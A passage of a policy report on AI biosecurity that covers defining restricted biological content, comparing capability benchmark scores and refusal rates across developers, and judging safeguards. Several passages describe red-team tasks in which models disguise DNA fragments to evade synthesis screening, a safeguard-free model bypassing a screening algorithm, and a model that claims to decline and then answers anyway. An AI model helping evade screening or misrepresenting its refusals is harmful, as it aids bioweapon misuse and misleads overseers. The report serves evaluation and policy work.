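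A flag also has different consequences in DNA synthesis and in AI. In DNA synthesis, it starts an inquiry. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes an emerging consensus that companies should then verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence. If so, the order can go ahead. A chatbot's filter has to decide within seconds and usually can't verify the user, so a flag tends to mean a refusal. If an AI definition flagged doubtful material as readily as the DNA tools do, it would block far more legitimate work, unless users could quickly get verified access.

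Because of these differences, developers can't simply extend the consortium's rubric and test sets to prose. Its procedure is easier to transfer because it doesn't depend on sequences. Developers could start from existing judgements, find where they conflict, give written reasons for each conflict they resolve, and openly mark the rest as disputed.

### A procedure for AI developers

The process used to draft BioTIER already provides part of a procedure for writing and agreeing a minimum definition. SecureBio developed the categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They defined the tiers first, then divided each tier into themes and described the mechanisms, methods and knowledge that each theme covers. Specialists wrote and approved prompts, and language models then scored each prompt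 for detail, creativity, skill and practicality. The specialists then wrote more prompts to fill the gaps.

The scoring also showed that the harmless prompts were generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the risky ones, mainly because many concern general knowledge about sensitive subjects. A filter trained on similar examples could treat length or practical detail as a sign of danger. Drafters of a shared definition could reduce this problem by pairing, for example, a long, practical question about harmless bacteria with an equally long and practical question that models should refuse.

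The drafting group would need to be broader than BioTIER's. Beal and Alexanian favour leadership by the DNA synthesis industry, partly because security officials find it easier to call something dangerous than to declare it safe, while companies have a commercial reason to identify harmless sequences. AI developers have a similar reason to keep the restricted category small. That could protect science from too much caution, but it could also produce a minimum so low that no company has to change anything. Biosecurity specialists and government officials could resist such a low minimum. Biologists, whose work suffers when models mistakenly refuse requests, could challenge restrictions that are too broad.

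The SBRC might be able to help assemble such a group. In a funding appeal, which naturally presents its work favourably, the consortium reports more than 30 member organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, and says it plans to work with AI developers on assessing the risk of sequences. It has money only until the end of 2026 and seeks between $162,500 and $539,800 for another year. Any large AI developer could easily pay that, but a group that depended on one developer's money would have trouble claiming independence.

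Once a group exists, it could begin with a short rubric limited to the narrow catastrophic tier. A first draft might have three questions, which reviewers would answer in order:

1. Does the text give specific, usable help with a purpose on the restricted list, such as evading DNA order screening? If so, withhold it.
2. Is it history, policy, general science, medical advice or a routine laboratory method, without details adapted to a restricted purpose? If so, answer it.
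3. If neither description clearly fits, mark it as disputed.

Both harmless questions would pass at the second step. If a question asked how a past weapons programme solved a technical problem, reviewers would have to consider whether the answer gave usable help before passing it, even though the question was about history. The words "specific" and "usable" still leave room for judgement, so the rubric would need many worked examples, including pairs that differ only in their level of detail.

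### Measuring disagreement

BioTIER kept only prompts on which its reviewers agreed, so the next group would have to measure how often reviewers disagree. It could ask reviewers to label the same texts "withhold", "answer" or "don't know", each working separately before any discussion. The texts should include real requests with personal details removed, passages from published papers and deliberately difficult cases.

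A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading because nearly all biological text is harmless. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5% of texts as dangerous, entirely at random. They will still agree on 90.5% of the texts, because both will mark 90.25% as harmless and 0.25% as dangerous. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

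If the reviewers agreed on 96% of the texts, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement on 96% of the texts would therefore be only moderate after allowing for chance. The group should also report results for borderline texts separately, because an overall figure can hide weaker results on difficult cases. The DNA tools' figure, for example, was 80.5% overall but 52.8% on controlled pathogens and toxins.

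The group would then have to decide how much agreement is enough to put a type of text on the restricted list. Requiring everyone to agree would let one reviewer keep any item off the list, and this becomes more likely as the number of reviewers grows. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 90% chance of marking a text as dangerous, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time, and at least nine will about 74% of the time. A threshold of nine out of ten would be more practical, provided the group records the dissenter's reasons and answers them, as the DNA consortium does with technical objections.

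Developers could also run their existing filters on the same texts, which would be the closest equivalent to the consortium's comparison of tools. The BioTIER results can't replace this comparison, because a model that answers a risky prompt may have weak safeguards. Its answer doesn't mean that its developer examined the question and judged it harmless.

### What to leave disputed and when to revise

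Every developer would have to withhold the texts agreed to be dangerous, and each could decide for itself about the disputed ones. A list of texts that models should provide would be just as useful. Four of the consortium's 13 proposals on the content of its rubric identified classes of low-risk sequence that companies could safely sell. A similar list for AI would limit over-refusal, which a minimum definition alone would not.

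Leaving disputed questions out of the pass mark would also make refusal tests fairer to developers that deliberately answer some of those questions. Testers could publish results for the disputed questions separately, so readers could see which developers are more cautious.

The group might leave every difficult item in the "disputed" category permanently, including much of BioTIER's dual-use tier and some of the most important questions. The definition would then settle only the cases on which developers already agreed. To guard against this, the group could publish the size of the category with each version and set a date for reconsidering its most dangerous items.

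Marshall and colleagues recommend periodic revision but set no timetable. The consortium took 11 months to produce its first version, and AI developers release several models in that time. A yearly edition with a faster route for urgent changes would be a reasonable compromise. More frequent editions would respond sooner to new research but make it harder to compare this year's test results with last year's. Minor wording corrections could take effect without a vote, as they do in the consortium.

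New biological knowledge should be one trigger for urgently revising the definition. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the weaknesses researchers most often study in DNA screening tools result from changes in biological understanding and from problems in public databases, and tend to affect several tools at once. Other triggers could include an outbreak in which scientists urgently need restricted information, or evidence that a filter based on the definition is blocking a field of ordinary research.

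### Would a precise definition help attackers?

A detailed list of what models must withhold could also show an attacker what to look for. Someone who knows little about biology may not know which of thousands of papers matter, and a rubric with examples would narrow the search. A definition that developers can apply more consistently is also likely to be more useful to an attacker. *Workshop Report Testing Sequence Screening* describes the same tension in DNA screening, where wider participation improves shared resources but also increases the chance of spreading hazardous information.

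The usual reply is tiered disclosure, which means publishing the general rules and giving the sensitive details only to people who need them. The consortium has published its method and overall results but releases the test sets only to qualified organisations under licence. Marshall and colleagues published nine example prompts and all of BioTIER's theme descriptions, and share the data on request. When they found a theme on which most models answered every question, they reported the gap but withheld the theme's name.

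NIST, by contrast, published its dataset of DNA fragments. This is easier to justify because the fragments came from public databases and each was only 200 letters long. Lists of select agents have also been public for many years. The secrecy a definition needs therefore depends on how detailed it is, and the broad categories could probably be public without helping an attacker much.

For AI, the public version could include the categories, the reasons for them, many harmless examples and the rates of agreement between reviewers. Developers and approved testers could also see the full rubric and the dangerous examples. Reports of newly discovered gaps could stay within an even smaller group until developers had fixed the gaps.

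This arrangement has drawbacks. A biologist whose request is refused may not be able to see the rule behind the refusal, and so can't argue effectively against that rule. Independent researchers may struggle to get access to the rubric, particularly if they work outside the countries and institutions that run the scheme. Small developers would also need access to apply it, and each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

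Tiered disclosure can't keep the definition entirely secret, because anyone can put hundreds of questions to a chatbot and note which ones it refuses. If all developers used the same definition, one model's refusals would reveal roughly what the others withhold. But a refusal reveals only that a subject is sensitive, which an attacker who thought to ask about it may already suspect. The rubric's worked examples would reveal more, including which details separate a harmless answer from a dangerous one, so they need the most protection.

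## Can biological capability scores be compared across developers?

A model's capability scores partly determine how strongly its developer protects it. Suppose one company reports that its model scored 45% on a virology test, and another reports 52%. These scores are evidence that the second model is better at virology, and so perhaps needs stronger safeguards, only if both companies gave the same test in the same way. Developers' reports often leave out the details a reader would need to check this.

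### What has to match

A score describes a particular system tested under a particular procedure. NTI defines both in the August 2026 programme of its working group on evaluation practice. The system is the model plus its instructions, its reasoning effort and other settings, the tools and software around it, and any safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluators' access to the model, how hard they try to draw out its best performance (elicitation), the scoring and the baseline for comparison. The same model can score differently if any of the other elements changes.

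Scores can depend heavily on the answer format. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. When OpenAI used it for its April 2025 report on o3, the model had to pick one correct answer to each question. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to select every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the single-answer format may have been too easy to reveal o3's progress. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

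Comparisons between models and human experts can also mislead when the two take different versions of a test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no scores for human experts, so Reed and colleagues added them. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. But Reed and colleagues point out that Gemini took an easier version of VCT than the experts did.

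TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page tracks scores on VCT because Anthropic has described the test as shared across major developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Using the same questions removes one source of difference between developers' scores, but they would still have to agree on everything else that affects the scores.

A model's name may not identify which version or setup was tested. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio, SecureBio's set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the newer model 68% and puts this about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures differ by about six points, although the test and evaluator were the same. Refusals could explain only part of the gap. The pre-release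 version refused 4.9% of the questions, and if SecureBio scored all of those as zero, excluding them would raise the score to about 56%. Changes to the model before release, or different software around it, may account for the rest.

Developers also choose settings according to what they want to learn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* explains that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, but runs its safety evaluations at the lowest setting it offers, to reflect the vast majority of use. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that a capability score and a safety score in the same document may come from different settings, and neither would be comparable with another company's result at a middle setting.

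Elicitation is probably the hardest condition to match, because it depends on the testers' skill and patience. For *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio's tests for AI agents, researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. In a real laboratory, a person passed each error message back to the model until the code ran, and all three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model had scored lower in simulation, so that score alone would have understated its ability. It could check its own code in the simulation, but the researchers suspect that it didn't always do so.

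### When a model refuses part of the test

How refusals are counted can reverse a ranking. On *ABC-Bench*'s task of designing DNA fragments, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%. But the published scores exclude refusals, and Opus refused more than half of its attempts. If each refusal counted as zero, Opus would score below 50% and Gemini would be far ahead.

Leaving refusals out better shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, while counting them as zero better shows what an ordinary user would get. But a model may refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be harder or easier than average, so leaving them out can skew the score. On SecureBio's test of work with high-concern human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and scored higher on the rest than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which answered nearly all the questions. A fairer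 comparison would use only the questions both models answered.

It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal, either. In SecureBio's protein-design tests, the pre-release GPT-5.5 would say it couldn't help, suggest a harmless alternative, and then give information that answered the original question. On one task it declined in every run and still earned points. Excluding those runs removes the evidence that the model could do part of the task.

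The cleanest solution is to test a version without safeguards, but developers can remove safeguards to different degrees and could describe any of the resulting versions as "safeguards off". OpenAI switched off its separate biological filters while SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The version close to the public release still refused a task that involved evading DNA order screening, because it was trained to. A "railfree" version, which had neither the filters nor the learned refusals, got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task.

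Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on biology and is available only to vetted users. Their biology scores could differ sharply, so it matters which product was tested.

### Is a seven-point gap real?

Return to the two companies, and suppose that the virology test has 300 questions. The first model answers 135 correctly (45%) and the second answers 156 (52%). The questions are only a sample of those that the testers could have asked, so part of the gap may be luck. If the models had answered separate random samples, the standard error of the gap would be

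√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 300 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −1 to 15 points. These results would be compatible with a large lead for the second model and also with no lead at all.

If both models answered the same 300 questions, a paired analysis may give a clearer result. It concentrates on the questions where only one of the models was right, since the others can't show which is better. Let b be the number that only the second model answered correctly, c the number that only the first did, and n the total number of questions. The standard error of the gap is then

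√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Pairing helps most when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If b is 30 and c is 9, the gap is still 21 questions, or seven points, but the interval narrows to about 3 to 11 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. If b is 81 and c is 60, the gap is the same, but the interval is almost as wide as it was without pairing.

A reader can't determine which case applies from the two percentages without also knowing each model's result on every question. Companies could tell a neutral analyst whether each answer was right or wrong without revealing the questions. The NTI working group couldn't act as that analyst under its current rules, which allow participants to discuss only public information.

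Published margins of error may not account for the choice of questions. SecureBio reports that the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on VCT, based on at least ten runs. A margin this small presumably describes how much the score varies between runs of the same test. Treating the 322 questions as a sample of virology problems in general gives a standard error closer to 3 points.

No calculation of this kind can detect a difference in settings. Suppose the first company ran its model at "high" reasoning effort and the second at "max", and neither reported its setting. If maximum effort would have let the first model answer 21 more questions correctly, both models would have scored 52%, so the setting accounts for the entire gap. A longer test would make readers more confident in a lead that came only from the setting. With 3,000 questions and the same percentages, the interval for separate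 samples would narrow to about 4.5 to 9.5 points.

### What developers report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is an attempt to make these differences visible. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What a developer's report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability tested, the kind of misuse it relates to, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and a sample question |
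| Test and scoring | The number of questions, the answer format, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to draw out its best performance |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's, or else another point of comparison |
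| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for review, and any notable disagreements |

Under STREAM, a report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if an independent body reviews those details and vouches for them in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can earn full marks if it describes the test thoroughly.

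Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it in October 2025 to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated grading, they compared the reports on 23. Eight of these were fully met for at least one test in at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met at all in any report.

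Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different details. For VCT, Google DeepMind reported margins of error but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no margins of error.

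None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons, but without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Without the elicitation details, they couldn't tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked the ability or that the testers had failed to elicit it.

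Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) gives a stranger example from the Claude Opus 4 report. In one trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant added risk. That would require a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and the report didn't give the scale. Publishing the scale seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

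The three developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Other companies had published less or nothing. The grading also involved judgement, although the companies had a chance to dispute it. Developers could fix some of the omissions by adding a sentence or two, and they could often copy a rival's practice.

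Later reports seem to have filled some gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) notes that an Anthropic report described its testing software, tools, reasoning mode, human baselines and use of versions without refusals. OpenAI's August 2026 statement about reasoning effort adds another detail that readers need. Neither establishes that an outsider could repeat the tests. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment. A company-wide grade helps readers judge a company's general practice, but anyone comparing two particular scores still has to look up how each company got them.

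### Whether two tests measure the same thing

Even if both companies met every STREAM criterion, NTI warns that full reporting can't show whether two procedures measure the same ability. One company might test "virology troubleshooting" by asking its model to find an error in a written protocol, while the other might give its model photographs of a failed experiment and ask what to do next. However well each test was documented, a score of 60% on one would have no known equivalent on the other.

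Results from *ABC-Bench* show that a comparison between two models can change from one task to a closely related one. Two of its tasks concern the same method of joining DNA. In the first, the model designs the fragments, and in the second, it writes code for a robot that joins them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on the first task and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%. On the second, Sonnet scored 51% and Gemini 100%. Judged on the first task alone, the models would have seemed equally capable at DNA assembly.

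To find out whether two tests measure the same thing, researchers must give both to the same models and see whether the results agree. Ideally they would also check the scores against what people achieve in a laboratory with each model's help. Such studies cost much more than filling in a template.

The working group plans to identify which test conditions must be held constant and which can vary if testers report them. It also plans to examine whether scores are stable across repeated runs and different graders, and whether tests still distinguish between the best models. Where the published evidence doesn't support a direct comparison, the group will say so and specify what further study is needed. Its first products should include common terms for types of evaluation, a shared reporting template and a list of research priorities.

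The group gives Chinese, European and American evaluators, who have had little technical contact, a regular place to compare methods. To make that possible, it doesn't publish its membership, and participants can't exchange exact prompts, unpublished data or ways around safeguards. These restrictions are reasonable for discussions of biological weapons between rival countries, but they mean the group can only recommend a comparative study, not run one. Its guidance will be voluntary, and it will not certify anyone's results.

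### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for comparison once every good model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight developers in 2025 and found that the three most common public ones were VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. Models had already largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP. Saturation can also occur well below 100% because some tests contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, a problem McCaslin and colleagues mention for the biology part of WMDP.

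Epoch AI also doubted that LAB-Bench and WMDP measured the right thing. One part of LAB-Bench inserts artificial errors into public protocols and asks models to find them, but an attacker could download the correct protocol. Many WMDP questions resembled science quiz questions. VCT seemed more informative because it asks about practical knowledge that people can't easily look up.

VCT scores still differ between models, but they are rising more slowly than before. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, scored about 54%, ten points above o3, which came out in April 2025. Models also have room to improve on SecureBio's other question-based tests.

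| SecureBio test | GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's Codex agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | about 60% |
| High-concern human pathogens | 64.7% | – |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | about 68% |

Both models beat every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions on World-Class Bio. Outscoring experts therefore no longer distinguishes one leading model from another, or this year's model from next year's, though the test scores themselves may still do so.

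Tests for agents are harder to saturate in principle, because an agent has to use software and complete several steps. *ABC-Bench* gave eight models three such tasks and compared their results with those of biologists who had doctorates or equivalent experience. The tasks were designing DNA fragments, programming a robot, and disguising DNA fragments to pass screening by DNA synthesis companies. The scores below exclude refused attempts.

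| | Fragment design | Evading DNA screening | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused over half) | refused all | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Two of the three tasks were close to saturation when the paper came out in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not in the table, matched Gemini's 100% on the robot task, so that task can't show which model is better. Scores on the screening task still had room to improve, probably because no published method exists for the models to follow. But the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models refused that task, so the most informative task had the fewest models to compare.

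The human scores are also less reliable than they look. Only 9 to 13 people completed each task, and they had to solve it by writing code. Biologists would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and some of the experts lost points through programming mistakes. The SecureBio team concedes that the format may have understated what the experts could do. Part of the models' large lead therefore comes from their programming skill.

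### Why a high score may say little about risk

A model that scores 52% on a knowledge test instead of 45% gives almost no extra help to an attacker held back by a lack of materials or laboratory skill. NTI's programme holds that a claim about risk needs a stated threat model (who the attacker is, what access they have and which steps they must complete) and evidence that the model would remove an obstacle to those steps or make the harm worse. Evidence that a model can troubleshoot failed experiments or use scientific tools supports such a claim better than evidence of factual knowledge does, provided that ability gets the attacker past a step they couldn't otherwise complete.

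SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how a score can differ from the actual threat. The version without refusals reliably found a way past one commercial screening algorithm, with a record score, but the method was already known and SecureBio judged that it would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. SecureBio's specialists also had the impression from open-ended conversations that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, which SecureBio's benchmark scores don't capture.

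A low score on an easy, properly run test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous. Epoch AI concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that models enabled amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because the tests didn't measure hands-on skill or access to laboratories. It still largely supported Anthropic's decision to strengthen the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because the scores had become too high to rule out the danger.

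Under this standard, almost no question test at its present level would justify relaxing safeguards on a capable model, and critics could object to that. Laboratory trials can provide better evidence, but the largest public one used models from mid-2025, and nobody can repeat such a trial for every release.

Even people who accept the same result may act on it differently. The working group plans an exercise in which participants each decide what the same published or invented finding means for safeguards and release. The group will then examine whether they differ because they read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers or apply different thresholds. If the disagreement is mostly about thresholds, more precise scores won't resolve it.

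### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons are most reliable when one evaluator gives every model the same test. SecureBio's public dashboard does this for models from nine companies, using a standard pipeline and identical configurations. If Gemini outscores Kimi on a test there by more than the margin of error, readers can reasonably conclude that Gemini is better at that test. The dashboard also combines scores into a single index, which helps track overall progress but does not show which abilities have improved.

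Identical settings may not elicit each model's abilities equally well, because instructions that suit one model may suit another badly. Evaluators can instead give each model its best settings, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. *ABC-Bench* used the greatest reasoning effort each provider supported, but one company's maximum may involve far more computation than another's. Evaluators could report results from both approaches, since readers can trust a ranking more if it is the same under both.

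Trends within one company are fairly reliable while the test and settings stay the same, since the same team usually tests both generations of models. The main danger is that a test can hide progress once it becomes too easy, as OpenAI's results for o1 and o3 show. Companies also base decisions on such comparisons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. This is a sound way to avoid repeating every investigation if the judgement about the earlier model was right, but it can't be used to compare Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra.

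Scores from two companies' own reports are the weakest basis for a ranking. A 15-point drop in o3's score coincided with a change of answer format, so a seven-point gap between reports with undocumented settings is close to meaningless. A 40-point gap on the same questions would probably remain despite most differences in procedure, provided the reports stated the format, safeguards and treatment of refusals.

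None of these comparisons can show by itself that one company's model is more dangerous than another's. A high rank is still a good reason to examine a model more closely, for instance by testing whether it helps people with the steps that now stop them. A regulator with time to investigate only two of ten new models could sensibly start with the two that score highest on a common test, as long as it didn't treat the other eight as safe.

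## Can developers' safeguards be compared?

A regulator who identified the two highest-scoring models would next need to know how well each company protects its model, but developers choose their own ways of showing this. One developer might report how many dangerous questions its model refuses, while another reports how long testers took to get past its filters, and neither figure can be converted into the other. GovAI's report on safeguards against biological misuse, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti, starts from the problem that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare, or how they should strengthen as models improve.

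This has already caused trouble outside biology. When Anthropic released its model Fable to the public, some people feared that users could get around its safeguards and access its cyber capabilities. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials improvised a response, and concerns about the safeguards reached Anthropic through informal contacts.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

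| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards wrongly block harmless prompts. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do. |
| Accounting for the deployment environment | 3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, instead of once per model. |
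| Treating safeguards as dynamic | 4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model's biological uplift grows within one capability tier. 5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings. |
| Preserving legitimate scientific use | 6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable. 7. Add other oversight where these programmes relax the model's restrictions. |

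Most of these concern reporting, as does STREAM, the standard for capability tests that Righetti also helped write. A company could follow the first three and still have weak safeguards, but readers would be able to see that they were weak.

The fourth is more demanding because a company would have to commit in advance. OpenAI's High tier covers everything between the High and Critical thresholds, so a model that has barely reached High may get the same protection as one that is close to Critical. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of BioTIER's risky prompts, and the newer GPT-5.5 refused only 52.3% in July 2026. Refusals are just one safeguard, and OpenAI may have strengthened others since. But without a stated rule for how protection should grow with ability, outsiders can't tell whether the drop matters.

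The breakdown by type of risk in the first recommendation would make it easier to interpret headline scores like BioTIER's, which combine two risk tiers. Suppose two models each refuse 318 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts, or 80%. One refuses all 249 prompts in the highest-risk tier and 69 of the 149 about dual-use research. The other refuses all the dual-use prompts but answers 80 of the highest-risk ones. Almost anyone would prefer the first model's safeguards, even though the two scores are the same.

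### Why both error rates are needed

A filter can fail by missing a dangerous prompt or by flagging a harmless one. Suppose users send a model one million biology prompts, of which 100 are dangerous. Filter A catches 95% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Filter B flags prompts more readily.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts caught | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
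| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 9,999 (1%) | 49,995 (5%) |
| Share of flagged prompts that are dangerous | 0.94% | 0.20% |
| Youden's J | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A company would make B look better by reporting only the first row, or A look better by reporting only the second. Youden's J, which combines the two rates, is the same for both filters. B stops four more dangerous prompts than A but raises about 40,000 more false alarms, or roughly 10,000 for each additional dangerous prompt stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those four prompts could lead to, and on whether flagged prompts are refused or only checked more closely.

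Benchmarks can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. Nearly three-quarters of BioTIER's prompts are risky, so filter A would correctly flag about 378 of them and wrongly flag one or two of the 144 harmless ones. Almost every flag on the benchmark would be right, but among the million prompts from users, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be. Only the developer knows what mix of questions its users send, so it would have to supply an estimate of that mix before anyone could work out how common false alarms would be in use.

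The harmless set is also too small to measure a low rate of mistaken refusals. If a model answers all 144 prompts, its true refusal rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single refusal. Asking the same 144 questions ten times, as SecureBio does, is no substitute for asking different ones. Harmless questions are easy to collect from students and textbooks, and leaking them would do no damage.

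Both rates depend on who decided which prompts are dangerous. *RefusalBench* has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set request the same kind of protein-design work, but one target is a harmless human protein, one comes from a serious pathogen, and one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest controls. This isolates the effect of the target. But the benchmark assigns risk levels by rules such as whether the organism is on the US select agent list, so a model that refused based only on that list could score very well. Designing a protein that binds to a listed toxin can be a step towards an antidote, so another benchmark might count the same request as harmless.

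### One model with several sets of safeguards

A company may offer the same model in its own chat product, through a programming interface (API) that other firms build on, on a partner's cloud platform, and to vetted researchers. The filters, account checks, monitoring and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) can differ between these deployments, so GovAI wants a separate judgement for each major one.

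Averaging a model's refusal rate across deployments would be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous questions in the company's chat product and 50% on a partner's platform, and the chat product handles 90% of the traffic. The average is 90.5%, but someone looking for dangerous information can use the same model on the partner's platform, so the 50% better describes the public's protection.

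*RefusalBench* gives some idea of how much a deployment's instructions can affect refusals. It tested five models with four alternative system prompts on 36 of its questions. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. These ranges are rough because they are based on only 36 questions. The ranking of providers stayed the same, but for some models a single refusal rate would be nearly meaningless without the instructions used to produce it.

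The stability of Anthropic's models fits the paper's suggestion that their refusals come largely from the route users take to reach them, and less from the models themselves. In the main test, the odds that an Anthropic model would refuse were about 21 times those for other providers' models, with an interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for the small number of models from each provider. But this difference between companies doesn't show which part of a company's system causes it. Sending the same questions to one Claude model through two platforms would be a more direct test.

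The software around a model can matter too. Wintermute and colleagues ran six of their ten models in two agent programs each and reported every pairing separately. They also point out that when a provider's filter blocks a request, nobody can observe whether the model itself would have refused. A test of the whole system therefore can't predict what would happen on a platform without that filter.

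One product may use two models. Anthropic's Fable passes most biology requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a refusal test of Fable would partly measure Opus 4.8. If another company's product answered everything with its newest model, comparing the products' refusal rates would not show that the models answering differed in capability.

A low refusal rate isn't a fault in the verified-access tier, so that tier needs a different kind of assessment. It should test whether the company lets in the right people and notices when one of them misuses the model, which is why GovAI made its seventh recommendation. Companies could report how many applicants they turn away and how quickly they detect test accounts that behave suspiciously, neither of which is measured by refusal benchmarks.

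### Scores that change within weeks

A developer can also change a deployment's safeguards without changing the model's name. On 2 July 2026, weeks after first testing four leading models on BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on them with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | 2 July 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
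| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

Chance can't explain the three large changes. Models don't always respond to a question in the same way, but SecureBio asked each of the 398 questions ten times per run, so even in the worst case, random variation should rarely move a score by more than about 2 points between runs.

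The changes reversed the ranking. Grok scored almost 35 points higher than Gemini in the first run and 5.5 points lower in July. If xAI had published Grok's first result (80.2%) and Google had published Gemini's July result (73.5%), a reader comparing them would have concluded that Grok was stricter, although by July Gemini was the stricter model.

Gemini's case also shows why it helps to know which safeguard produced a refusal. None of its refusals in the first run came from blocks at the API, but almost all of them did in July. If Google added a filter and didn't change the model itself, Gemini might still refuse only about 45% of the risky prompts without the filter. The July score would then be accurate for the access route SecureBio tested but far too high for any route without the filter.

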